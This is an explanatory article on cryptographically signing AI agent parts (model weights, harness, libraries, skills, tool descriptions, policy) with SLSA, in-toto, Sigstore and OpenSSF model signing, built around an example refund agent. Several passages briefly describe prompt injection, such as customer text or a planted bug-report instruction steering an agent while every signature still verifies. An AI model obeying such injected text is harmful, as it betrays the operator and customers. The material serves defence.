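# Signing the software, configuration and policy of AI agents

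## The parts of an AI agent and what a signature proves

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as searching files, sending messages or making payments, and ordinary program code carries them out. Developers build agents from parts supplied by several companies and often by strangers. Anyone who can change one of those parts may be able to change what the agent does. Makers of conventional software address the same problem with digital signatures. A phone, for example, installs an update only after checking that the expected company signed it. Signing an agent extends this practice to material that engineers have rarely treated as software, including instructions in plain English.

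### The parts and who supplies them

Suppose an online shop runs a refund agent. The agent has one commercial language model and one harness, the program that gives the model instructions and runs the actions it picks. It uses one third-party library, a package of code that connects to the payment service, and one refund skill, a folder of written instructions on handling returns. A system prompt gives the model its standing instructions before every conversation, and a policy caps each refund at 200 dollars. The harness also gives the model a short description of the payment tool, because the model picks tools based on their descriptions.

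| Part | Usual supplier | In the refund agent | What one change could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | A model developer | A commercial model | A new version judges doubtful claims more leniently |
| Harness | An agent vendor or the operator's engineers | A program the shop wrote | A bug drops earlier messages, and the agent pays twice |
| Libraries | Open-source maintainers | The payment package | A hijacked release copies the payment credentials |
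| Skills | In-house experts or strangers on a public registry | The refund skill | A deleted line removes the receipt check |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool server | A note on the payment tool | New wording makes the model pick the tool more often |
| Configuration | The operator, on top of the vendor's defaults | The system prompt and choice of model | A request for shorter answers lowers their quality |
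| Policy | The operator's security or finance staff | The 200-dollar cap | An extra zero raises the cap to 2,000 |

Few operators make their own model. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, which cover 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025, most agents run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families with other companies' software on top, and no single entity bears clear responsibility for the whole. An operator that uses a model over the internet never holds the weights, the numbers that training produced, so it has no file to check and must trust the provider about which version answered.

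An agent can get noticeably worse without any change to its model's weights. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained about its answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it shipped a harness change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the agent seem forgetful. On April 16 it added a system-prompt line that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and, in most cases, final answers to 100. The line passed weeks of internal testing, but engineers later removed prompt lines to measure the effect of each and found that this one lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. Developers who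 called the same models directly, without Anthropic's harness, were unaffected.

Libraries bring in code that the operator did not write and may never have read. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that access controls and logs in perfect working order will still identify, authorise and record an agent whose dependency someone replaced yesterday with a compromised version. (Both work at Aurite AI, a vendor of such controls.) Sometimes nobody even has to edit a file. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 2,660 public repositories that contain assembled setups for coding agents. Of the 1,063 that configure tool servers, the programs that offer tools to an agent, 24.5% name at least one server package without saying which version. The same line of configuration can then start a different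 program next month. The study counted what the files declare, in repositories that tend to advertise agent tooling, so the figure does not show how often anyone actually ran a changed package. (Kapner and colleagues call this whole layer of files the "harness", a wider use of the word than the usual one.)

A skill is a folder that holds a central instruction file called SKILL.md, along with installation scripts, other code, dependency lists and settings, according to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which warns that an update can silently alter a skill. People find and install skills through public registries such as ClawHub and skills.sh (*MalSkills*, 2026). Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and a few dozen products now implement it, according to *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class* (2026), from George Washington University's open-source office,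 GW OSPO. The same essay notes that a skill's user has, by design, less expertise than its author and is therefore badly placed to spot an error. A skill can also widen permissions. Kapner and colleagues explain that a skill in Claude Code may include an entry that preapproves certain tools for the turn in which it runs, although any rules that deny those tools still apply.

Many tool descriptions reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in late 2025. The descriptions can affect permissions as well as the model's choices. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains, an application might approve a tool automatically if a trusted server labels it read-only, and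 ask the user to confirm if the label is "destructive". A false label could remove that human check. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification therefore has applications treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Signatures are one way to identify trusted servers.

Policy differs from the agent's other written parts because it can be enforced whether or not the model reads it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a gateway that intercepts each tool call and evaluates it outside the agent's code. A cap enforced there still holds if someone persuades the model to ignore its instructions. Oswal and Cadeddu consider checks inside the agent's own process the weakest kind, because the same team modifies the checks and the agent in the same deployment. However, moving the rules outside the agent makes the policy file an attractive target for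 tampering.

### Digest, signature, certificate, trust anchor

Suppose the refund policy contains the line `max_refund = 200`, and an intruder adds a zero.

The shop's finance team can protect the file in two steps. First it computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the file, with a public function that anyone can run. SHA-256, a widely used one, gives 256 bits whether the file holds one line or a billion model weights, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. Then the team signs the digest. It holds two mathematically linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it hands out. Under the US government's signature standard, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only the holder of the private key can generate a signature, and anyone with the public key can verify it. In symbols, with H for the digest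 function:

- The team computes `d = H(file)` and `s = Sign(private key, d)`, and ships the file together with `s`.
- The server computes `Verify(public key, H(received file), s)` and gets a yes or a no.

With the extra zero, the server computes a digest that bears no resemblance to the original. The signature `s` was made for the old digest, so the check fails and a properly configured server refuses to load the policy. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (1993) states that any change will "with very high probability" produce a different digest, causing the signature to fail. Stronger functions have since replaced the one it specified. A stray space at the end of the line would also fail the check, because the digest is computed from every character, including those that don't affect the policy's meaning.

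The intruder can compute a new digest for the altered file but can't sign it without the private key. The intruder could instead generate a new key pair, sign the altered file with it, and send the server the new public key along with the file. The signature would then verify against that key, so the protection depends on which public keys the server trusts.

Certificates address this. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a named person or organisation. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) explains that the signer usually sends a public key to a certification authority, which confirms the signer's identity and returns a certificate. The authority's own key needs backing too, and this chain ends at a trust anchor, a key or certificate that someone installed on the verifying machine beforehand and that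 the machine accepts without further proof. The shop's server rejects the intruder's new key because it does not lead back to any anchor on the server. An intruder who can add an anchor to the server can get the new key accepted, so an anchor's trustworthiness depends on how people install, store and manage it.

### Chains of keys and chains of stages

NIST's glossary entry for "chain of trust" gives several meanings, including the relations between suppliers and their customers and the start-up of a computer, in which each software module measures the next before handing over control. Signing an agent requires two kinds of chain, one of keys and one of stages.

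A chain of keys shows who made a signature. In the refund example, the shop's head of security keeps a root key offline and installs its public half on the server as the trust anchor. She uses the root key to sign a certificate for the finance team's key, and the finance team uses its own key to sign the policy. The server checks the policy against the finance key and the finance certificate against the root. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* (Cooper, Dzambasow and colleagues, 2005) calls such a series of certificates a certification path. This lets the shop give the finance team a new key without changing the anchor on the server, but it also concentrates risk in the root key. The same guide notes that web browsers ship with dozens to more than a hundred trusted authorities, and that the compromise of any one authority's private key may compromise the entire system.

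The shop's harness begins as source code, is built into an installable program, and is then released, deployed and run on a server. If whoever is responsible for each stage signs a record of the digests of what went in and what came out, a verifier can compare the records to trace how the program got there. The build's output must have the same digest as the release's input, and so on down to the program that the server loaded. Such a signed record is called an attestation, and one that covers the source, the build system and its settings is called provenance. Newer services let people sign with short-lived keys tied to a login, which is called keyless signing. A system prompt has no build, so its chain is shorter, perhaps only an edit, an approval and a deployment. Model weights and skills come as folders of many files and need a signature format that covers the whole folder.

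The two chains meet at every record, because a verifier has to check the record's signature through a chain of keys before relying on its contents, but they can fail separately. If an intruder edits the harness's source code before the build and nobody checks where the source came from, the release team will sign the altered program with its genuine key, and every certificate will be valid. An intruder who installs a false trust anchor on the server can forge a complete and consistent set of records for stages that never took place.

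### What a passing check establishes

When the server accepts the refund policy, the shop knows that the file has not changed since somebody signed it, and that the signature came from the private key that the certificate ties to the finance team. It can also show an auditor both facts, because anyone with the public key can repeat the check. Chen, Moody and colleagues, in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, call this last property non-repudiation, since the signer "cannot easily repudiate the signature at a later time." The word "easily" matters because a finance clerk could still claim that somebody stole the key. Cooper and colleagues at NIST are similarly careful, writing that a signature identifies who controlled the code when it was signed.

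A valid signature does not show that the signed content is any good. Schorlemmer, Burmane and colleagues (2025) stress in *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* that signing does not guarantee correctness and that signed software may still have bugs. As a small example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule for a refund tool in Cedar, the company's policy language. The stated requirement is a limit of 500 dollars or less, but the rule permits only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly 500. A signature on that file would still verify. The Claude Code changes are a more serious example. Anthropic made all three on purpose and released them through its normal process, so valid signatures on the releases would not have warned anybody.

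A signature does not show that the signer is honest. Someone who writes a malicious skill can sign it as easily as anyone else. Cooper and colleagues at NIST include stolen private keys, signed malicious code and certificates issued to the wrong party in their list of threats. In such cases, checking the signature gives investigators a lead if the key belongs to a real person they can reach.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the file is the latest version. Suppose the shop raised its cap to 500 dollars for the holiday season, signed that policy, and went back to 200 in January. An intruder could put the December file back on the server without needing the signing key, and the check would pass because the file is unchanged. Security engineers call this a rollback attack. A time stamp on the signature records when the team signed the file, but a verifier still needs another source to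 know that a newer version exists.

Agents pose an additional problem because they act on text that nobody signed. A customer might write in the complaint box that a supervisor has already approved the claim, and the model might act on this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes the general case, in which an attacker's text takes over an agent in the middle of a session while its credentials stay valid, the digest of its model still matches and every cryptographic check passes. In the refund agent, all the signed files would be intact and the policy would still block any refund over 200 dollars, but it would allow ten refunds of 200 dollars each.

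## Signed records from source code to release

The harness is the part of the refund agent that most resembles ordinary software. It has source code, a build and a release, and engineers already have tools for signing records of each step. in-toto provides a format for the records, Sigstore provides a way to sign them, and SLSA sets requirements for the systems that store source code and build programs from it. One release can use all three. For example, a build platform can write a provenance record in in-toto's format and sign it through Sigstore to meet a SLSA level.

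### A signed plan and a signed record of each step

in-toto starts from a plan. The owners of a software project write and sign a file called a layout, which lists the steps between source code and finished product and names the people or machines that may perform each one. According to in-toto's *Getting started*, whenever an authorised party performs a step, the tool gathers information about the command and the related files and stores it in a file of "link metadata". That party signs the link file with its own key.

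Suppose the shop's layout for its harness has three steps: approve the source, test it and build the package. Either of two senior engineers may approve the source. The layout accepts only the test server's key for the tests and only the build server's key for the build. It also requires the source that enters the build to have the same digest as the source the engineer approved.

Before installing a release, the shop's server checks the owners' signature on the layout against its trust anchor. It then looks for a link file for every step, checks that an authorised key signed each one, and compares the digests from one step to the next. An in-toto layout can also specify inspections, which are checks the server runs itself at this stage, such as unpacking the release to compare its contents with the approved source.

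If an engineer changes the source after approval, the digests do not match. Building the package on a laptop produces a signature from the wrong key, and skipping the tests leaves a link file missing. But the record of an approval is the same whether the engineer studied the change or did not read it.

Suppliers can define part of the plan. The maintainers of the payment library could write their own steps in a sublayout, and the shop's server would check those too. The shop would then depend on the maintainers' choice of steps as well as on their keys.

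### Signing with a login instead of a stored key

Each of these signatures needs a private key, and a key that sits on a server for years gives a thief years to find it. Sigstore, an open-source service, avoids this through keyless signing. When the shop's build platform releases a new version of the harness, signing works like this:

1. The build job obtains an identity token from the platform. The token is a short signed statement that the job belongs to the workflow `release.yml` in the repository `shop/refund-harness`. (A workflow is the script that tells the platform how to build the program. A person signing by hand would log in with an email account instead.)
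2. The job generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the workflow's identity. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The job signs its record with the private key.
5. It sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which adds an entry to a public, append-only list and returns a signed receipt.
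6. The job deletes the private key.

The certificate will have expired long before most people install the release. A trusted timestamp on the signature, from the log or from a separate time-stamping service, shows that the job signed while the certificate was still valid.

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes how a verifier can use these pieces to check an agent's "card", a document that describes the agent to other software. The verifier loads Sigstore's trusted root material as its trust anchor and verifies the signature against the Fulcio certificate. It then compares the signer's identity with the expected repository and workflow, confirms that Rekor holds the signing event, and extracts the provenance. Without the identity comparison, the other checks would be nearly worthless, because anyone with a suitable login can get a genuine Fulcio certificate.

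*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) recounts the argument by Sigstore's designers that temporary keys drastically reduce the burden of managing keys. Security then depends on the login. Someone who takes over an account that may sign for the shop can get a valid certificate, and Fulcio has no way to detect the takeover. The shop could notice it if somebody is watching the log, where an entry from `release.yml` on a night when nobody released anything would be a strong warning. A public log can also reveal the names of private repositories. Where that is a problem, the SLSA specification suggests time-stamping services.

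### How far to believe the build record

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines that grade software by how hard its records would be to fake. It has separate tracks for source code and builds, and the *Build* track runs from Level 0, which requires nothing, to Level 3. Level 1 requires provenance, a record of how the package was built. The record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge, so it mostly helps with honest mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform that signs the provenance. Level 3 also requires that platform to be hardened against its own users.

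Levels 2 and 3 have different requirements, but they are easy to confuse because both involve a signed record from a hosted service and the two records can look alike.

| Property | Build Level 2 | Build Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resistance to forgery by the platform's users | Some control must exist, with no minimum strength | Strong resistance |
| Contents of the record | The platform supplies the required fields, but users' build steps may supply others, such as the list of dependencies | The platform generates or verifies every field, except the names and digests of the output files |
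| Signing key | Only the platform component that writes the record should have access | Build steps must have no access |
| Influence between builds | No requirement | One build must not affect another, including through leftover files or a shared cache |
| External parameters (the inputs a user can set) | Some may be missing | The record must list them all |

The exception for output digests does little harm, because a build step that can report any digest could also have produced any file.

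In practice, the levels differ in whom the verifier has to trust. According to a 2026 SLSA post, a developer who can influence the pipeline can compromise the build at Level 2, so the verifier has to trust every such developer. At Level 3, the verifier trusts the platform. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that they don't write themselves, so the verifier also has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

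Level 3 ensures that a well-intentioned build runs securely, but it allows that build to send work to a machine outside the platform. It does not cover a malicious insider at the build platform, although a second party that rebuilds the package independently might expose one. The level also applies to one package at a time, so the shop's harness could reach Level 3 while the payment library inside it has no provenance.

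A faithful build of tampered source code is still tampered. The Source Track, which SLSA (2025) added in version 1.2 in November 2025, covers the stage before the build. Tracks for build environments and dependencies were still in development at that point. Under SLSA's *Source* requirements, Level 1 requires the code to be in a version control system. Level 2 requires that system to keep a continuous, unalterable history and issue signed evidence of who changed what, and when. Level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules, such as a requirement that tests pass before a change enters the main branch. Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch.

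The control must be continuous, so if an engineer turns off the testing rule for an afternoon to push an urgent fix, the organization can claim the control again only from a later revision onward.

The system that hosts the code condenses this evidence into a signed summary for each revision, so that a verifier doesn't have to interpret every review and test. The specification's list of permitted level labels for the summary stops at Level 3, probably by oversight, so an organization that wants to require two-person review may have to agree on an extra label with its code host.

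### From a commit to an installed harness

Suppose an engineer at the shop fixes a bug that made the agent pay twice. A colleague approves the change, and the code host merges it into the main branch as a new commit, a snapshot of the source with its own digest. The host signs a summary for that commit. The release workflow starts on a hosted platform, which fetches the commit on a fresh machine and builds the package `refund-harness`. The platform writes and signs a provenance record that lists the package's digest, the repository, the workflow, the branch and the commit. The package and its record go to the shop's private registry, and the server that runs the agent downloads both.

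The server needs two things before it can judge them. It needs a list of trusted build platforms, with the highest level at which the shop trusts each one, and it needs the expected values for the package called `refund-harness`. SLSA's *Build* guidance for verifiers, combined with the checks on source code, then comes to this:

1. Compute the digest of the downloaded package.
2. Verify the signature on the provenance. With Sigstore, this includes tracing the certificate to the trusted root, confirming that the signature dates from the certificate's lifetime, and finding the log entry.
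3. Compare the digest in the provenance with the one from step 1.
4. Confirm that the record is build provenance in the expected format.
5. Look up the signer and build platform in the trusted list, and reject the package if its level is below the one the shop requires.
6. Check that the source repository is `shop/refund-harness`.
7. Compare the build type and the external parameters, including the workflow and branch, with the expected values. Reject the package if there is a parameter the server doesn't recognise.
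8. Take the commit from the provenance and fetch the code host's summary for it. Verify the summary's signature, then check the commit, the repository, the branch, the result and the source level.
9. Check the provenance of the libraries inside the package, as far as it exists.
10. Install the package only if steps 1 to 8 succeed.

SLSA treats step 9 as optional because some ingredient, such as the compiler that built the compiler, will nearly always lack a record. Step 8 is weaker at Level 2, where a user's build steps may fill in the list of resolved dependencies. SLSA's format normally puts the commit in that list, so a malicious build could record a well-reviewed commit and compile something else. At Level 3 the platform has to generate or verify the list.

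Many of these checks are necessary because almost anyone can get a valid attestation for a package. SLSA assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish to the registry but can't write to the official source repository. Here is how that attacker, and a stronger one who gets inside the workflow, would fare against the shop's server.

| What the attacker does | Server accepts any valid attestation | Server requires this source, this workflow and this build platform |
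| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the repository, adds a hidden payment, and builds the copy on the same platform | Installs | Rejects: wrong repository |
| Builds the shop's real code with a test option that turns off confirmations | Installs | Rejects: unexpected parameter |
| Builds altered code on a private server and signs with a personal login | Installs | Rejects: unknown platform |
| Gets malicious code to run inside the shop's own release workflow | Installs | Installs |

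The danger in the last row is real. In the TanStack compromise of May 2026, malicious packages carried valid attestations that named the correct repository, workflow and platform. The stricter policy still stops attackers who have to work from outside the pipeline, and there are many more of them than attackers who can get inside it.

Someone has to supply the expected values. The shop knows where its own harness comes from, but it has to choose a method for the payment library. It could accept the first version it sees and raise an alarm if a later one comes from a different source, but this wouldn't protect it if the first version was already bad. It could instead get the values from the library's producer over an authenticated channel. In some ecosystems there is little need to choose a method. For example, a package in the Go programming language is named after the location of its source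 repository, so the name gives the expected source.

### Do hardened registries make signing redundant?

All of this takes work, and registries have been improving their own security. PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript authenticate publishers and control who may upload what. If a registry does that well, it could publish a digest for each package, and developers could skip the signatures. Kalu and Davis (2025) accept part of this objection in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*. They write that signing can be redundant for a package that travels straight from a hardened registry to its user, because the registry has already vouched for the publisher and the contents at download.

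Their reply is that software often travels further. Companies keep copies of packages in internal caches, public mirrors replicate whole registries, and military networks import software on removable media. The registry's access controls and audit logs do not go along with the copies, whereas a signature does. Kalu and Davis count the parties that a user has to trust under each arrangement:

| How the software travels | Parties to trust | Kalu and Davis's view of signing |
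| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly from producer to user | 2 | Unnecessary to optional |
| Through a central registry | 3 | Optional to important |
| Through a registry and then mirrors, caches or proxies | 4 | Important |

The count assumes secure connections between parties that deal with each other directly, and it assumes that mirrors and caches may be insecure.

The argument for signing is weaker in the last row than it appears. Suppose the shop fetched the payment library straight from the registry on Monday and wrote its digest into the harness's configuration. On Friday the server downloads the same version from an internal cache that an intruder has altered. The digest doesn't match, so the server rejects the file without needing a signature, even though another party is involved. A signature becomes useful when the shop wants a version whose digest it hasn't already obtained from a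 source it trusts, such as next month's security fix.

Kalu and Davis partly avoid this problem by defining signing to include digests that a publisher issues through its own authenticated channel. That makes their position easier to defend, but also closer to the objector's proposal. The remaining disagreement is whether the digest should come from the registry or the publisher.

A publisher's signature is safer than a digest from the registry, because an intruder who controls the registry can change the digest as well as the package. In 2013 an intruder broke into RubyGems.org, the registry for the Ruby language, and its operators had to rebuild the service and verify the packages. In 2016 a bug there could have let someone replace certain uploaded files. A signature protects users in such cases only if they learned which signer to expect from somewhere other than the registry. If their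 software gets that information from the registry, the intruder can change it too.

Counting parties also leaves out how likely each one is to fail, so a careless mirror adds as much to the total as a well-run one. The count starts when the producer hands over the finished package, so it misses attacks inside the build. By Kalu and Davis's reasoning, the shop hardly needs to sign its own harness if it sends the program directly from its own build platform to its own server. They make an exception where someone needs a portable audit trail, and a company whose software pays out money probably needs one.

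So their case is strongest for software that leaves the registry and for versions the user hasn't seen before. It is also reasonable as insurance against a failure of the registry itself. They discuss such a failure more briefly than the trip through mirrors, but it seems to deserve more weight.

Kalu and Davis extend the argument to coding agents, which sometimes recommend or install packages under names the model has made up. Attackers can register such names in advance. Kalu and Davis argue that signing would give an agent something to check before it adds a package and would make it harder to impersonate a trusted publisher. Both points are true, but neither helps much with an invented name, because there is no genuine publisher to impersonate and the attacker can sign the package with a real identity. The agent would need a list of acceptable publishers, and that list would then provide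 most of the protection.

### When an agent writes the code

Another agent may have written part of the refund agent's harness. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. The records described so far show which account a commit came from and which review it passed, but not which model wrote it, what the model had read beforehand, or which tools it used.

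SLSA's highest source level requires two "trusted persons" to agree to each change, and defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised. If an engineer asks an agent for code and submits it under her own name, she counts as one of the two, so only one colleague has to approve it. If the agent submits the same code from its own account, two human reviewers have to approve it. Openly labelling the code as the agent's therefore requires an extra reviewer, which gives a hurried team a reason to submit agents' work under people's names.

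An organisation can also exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review. SLSA's examples are simple automation, such as a program that moves code between repositories, and its definition requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or codebase. A coding agent might meet that definition, yet a stranger could still change what it writes by planting instructions in a bug report it reads.

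*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record for the authoring stage, with two layers. Kainan and Hershman both work at JFrog, which sells software registries. The first layer is a log of each agent session, with the name and version of the harness and a timestamped list of events: the prompts, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and its replies. The log can also record both the model requested and the model that answered. The second layer is an in-toto attestation about the finished commit. It contains the digest of every session log, the person accountable for the work, and the time the work started and ended. It may also list the tools, the guidelines the agent received, the task and the human reviewers.

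In the refund example, the attestation for the double-payment fix might point to two sessions, one in which an agent found the bug and one in which it wrote the repair. If a tool server in the second session later turned out to be malicious, the shop could search for every commit whose sessions used that server. A list of the harness's components wouldn't help, because the tool server was never part of the finished program.

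The sessions take place before the commit exists, so they can't record its identifier. Kainan and Hershman use a shared process identifier to connect the sessions and sign the attestation after the commit. They also recommend waiting until the change reaches the company's main branch, because developers often rewrite local commits, which changes their identifiers.

A gate then checks the attestation before the change can merge or go into production. It verifies the signature against an authorised signer, confirms the commit, and recomputes the digest of each log. If the attestation is missing, the gate blocks the change. On GitHub, it has to do this by reporting a failure, because a check that reports "skipped" counts as satisfied.

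Rules that compare fields, such as a list of approved models, are straightforward to enforce. For questions like whether the agent kept to its task, Kainan and Hershman suggest having another model read the logs and sign its verdict. That verdict can be wrong, and the signature shows only who issued it.

Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature does not prove that every session was reported or that every recorded event is true. Their sample log accidentally illustrates the second point, since it pairs a session from April 2026 with a model version labelled 20260701, which looks like a date in July. An engineer who pastes in code from a browser chatbot might leave no log, and if two other sessions did leave logs, the record would still look complete at the gate. The design puts the logs and the signing key out of reach of the agent's tools to keep the agent from editing its own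 history.

Human review is the weakest field. The attestation must name an owner, but the list of reviewers is optional in the general format and contains only logins or email addresses. An approval that the code host recorded at the time would be better evidence than a name that the agent's own software filled in, though neither would show whether the reviewer understood the change.

### What reasoning about a design can establish

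Most of the evidence so far comes from analyzing designs. This analysis can prove conditional claims, such as that a package built from an attacker's copy will not install if build steps cannot reach the signing key and the server insists on the right repository. It can also expose a flaw without an experiment, as with the commit field at Build Level 2. But it cannot establish that a particular platform keeps its key out of reach, or that the shop's server checks the repository.

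The *in-toto security self-assessment* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source infrastructure projects, states that in-toto's guarantees are "heavily dependent on the deployment's practices". Kainan and Hershman describe the components of their system but do not report on them in operation.

Applying a design to past attacks is a somewhat harder test. *In-Toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) does this with 30 software supply-chain compromises that had affected hundreds of millions of users. Using real attacks guards against a design that works only on invented threats. But the attackers had not been trying to get around in-toto, and the analysis had to assume that the victims would have configured it sensibly.

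To test part of its setup, the shop can have an engineer copy the harness's repository, build the copy on the same platform, put the resulting package in the registry with its valid attestation, and check whether the server installs it.

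## Signing model weights, skills and tool descriptions

The shop's harness reaches the server as one package with one digest, but a language model usually arrives as a folder containing several weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. A skill is also a folder. For both, the signature has to cover the list of files as well as their contents.

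These parts are also harder to inspect than code. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), said on its podcast that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious and that users find out only when they run it. Google (2025) warns that an attacker could alter the weights slightly or plant a behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. Some model file formats also let an attacker hide ordinary code in the file.

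Anyone can read a skill, but a scanner has trouble judging prose. The instruction "Approve the claim if the customer sounds upset" contains no suspicious code but could cost the shop a lot of money. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) quotes Cisco's warning to users of its skill scanner that "no findings does not mean no risk". Bhardwaj's tool tries to do better by proving that a skill cannot reach resources beyond those it declares. For the refund skill, such a proof could rule out access to the customer database, but it couldn't show that the refund rules are sensible.

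### One signature for a whole folder

Older signing methods work poorly for these folders. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes problems with two such methods. If a publisher signs the whole model as a single package, a small edit to the configuration file means signing and distributing everything again, and a user who needs one part has to download all of it. If the publisher signs each file separately, a user can combine the tokenizer from one version with the weights from another, and every signature will still pass. A digest function can read a file piece by piece, so Red Hat overstates the problem in saying that checking a single large package means loading it all into memory. Time is a bigger problem, because a processor that hashes one gigabyte a second needs more than two minutes for a 131-gigabyte model, the size of a Llama 3.1 version in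 NVIDIA's catalogue.

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) uses one signature over a list of files. It works as follows:

1. The signing tool computes a digest of every file in the folder. It can split very large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It writes the paths and digests into a list called a manifest, in a fixed order and layout, so that the same folder always gives the same manifest.
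3. It puts the manifest in an in-toto statement and signs the statement.
4. It stores the statement, the signature and the material needed to check them in one separate file, in the bundle format that Sigstore uses.

For the refund skill, a simplified manifest with shortened digests might look like this:

```
SKILL.md                     5e1c…
scripts/check_receipt.py     a90f…
references/returns.md        17d4…
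```

The signature is stored in a separate, "detached" file next to the signed files and leaves them unchanged, so the same method works for any model format. The tool can also compute one root digest from the whole list, which other records, such as a provenance attestation, can use as a short reference to the model.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to sign: with a bare key, a self-signed certificate, a certificate from a company's own authority, or a keyless identity. Maruseac recommends keyless signing, but his group kept the other methods for organisations that already have a signing system.

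To verify a model, the tool checks the signature on the manifest, then computes the digests of the files on disk and compares them with those in the manifest. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing IBM's Granite model and deleting its configuration file, after which a repeat check failed. The user also has to specify whose signature to expect. IBM's *Signature verification* has users require both the identity `granite.preview@ibm.com` and IBM's own login service. Requiring the login service helps because another one might vouch for the same address after weaker checks. IBM still calls the feature experimental.

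The signer can leave files out of the manifest, and by default the tool skips Git's own files. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1 records the omitted paths in the signature, and the verifier can then skip them automatically. Anything in a skipped path can change without failing the check, so an operator should read the list of skipped paths before relying on the result.

The verifying program can also have bugs. In version 1.0, the command-line tool could report that a check had passed, and exit with a success code, when the check had failed. An automated pipeline that relied on that exit code would have loaded a tampered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed this.

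### Who signs a published model

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends that producers sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It suggests signing again at publication. Maruseac described interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a checkpoint, a saved state from the middle of training. Training restarted from the altered file and produced a model with poor accuracy. A signature on the finished model would still have been valid, because the weights were damaged before signing. Signing each checkpoint and verifying it before a restart would have caught the change, unless the saboteurs could also sign.

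Hubs often sign models late. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed every model just before publishing it in its NGC catalogue. The catalogue includes the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 mentioned above, with a badge marking it as signed. Users check that signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it ties the files to NVIDIA's release but gives no evidence about what happened to them between Meta's training run and the signing.

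OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's hub for models and data sets. When an author uploads a model in the usual way, the upload software signs it under the author's Kaggle identity. Kaggle then verifies the signature and displays the result. Signing takes no effort from authors, which probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the signature format.

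Users still have to know which account is Meta's, because a spoofed account gets valid signatures too. OpenSSF is therefore only partly right that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. The hub also acts as the login service in this design, so an intruder who controlled it could sign models in any author's name.

If a model itself is faulty, its signature is evidence of who released it, so the Coalition for Secure AI is too optimistic when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures".

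### Several attestations in one file

| Release | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| Library 1.0, April 2025 | First stable version |
| OMS specification, June 2025 | Separates the format from the Python library, so that developers can write compatible tools in other languages |
| Library 1.0.1, 2025 | Fixes the false success report and accepts signatures in an older test format that companies had already put into use |
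| Library 1.1, October 2025 | Hardware keys, private Sigstore services, and an option to ignore unsigned files |
| Library 1.2 | Maruseac said in mid-2026 that it would come soon |
| Version 2, planned | One file for all attestations about a model |

Version 2 is meant to reduce the number of attestation files a model needs. An OMS file holds only one kind of statement, but besides the signature on its files, a model may have a provenance record, a list of components, a security approval and several test results. Someone may then compress the model and produce another set for the compressed version. A model with a few files of weights could end up with dozens of attestation files.

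The initial proposal was a text file with one signed attestation per line. ralphbean, in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, follows such a file from the producer to a public hub, a company's security team, its internal registry and its quality team, each of which adds lines. Every line has its own signature, so nobody can alter a line unnoticed. But no signature covers the whole file, and anyone who can edit it can delete a line.

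Suppose the shop decides to run its own model, and the file has four lines: the publisher's signature, the provenance, the security team's approval, and a quality report showing that the model failed on refund decisions. If an impatient manager deletes the fourth line, the other three still verify.

If the publisher's signature also covered the attestation file, the first legitimate addition to the file would break the signature. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean therefore argues for leaving other attestations out of the model signature. A company may also have good reasons to drop some lines from the file, and doing so would break a signature that covered them.

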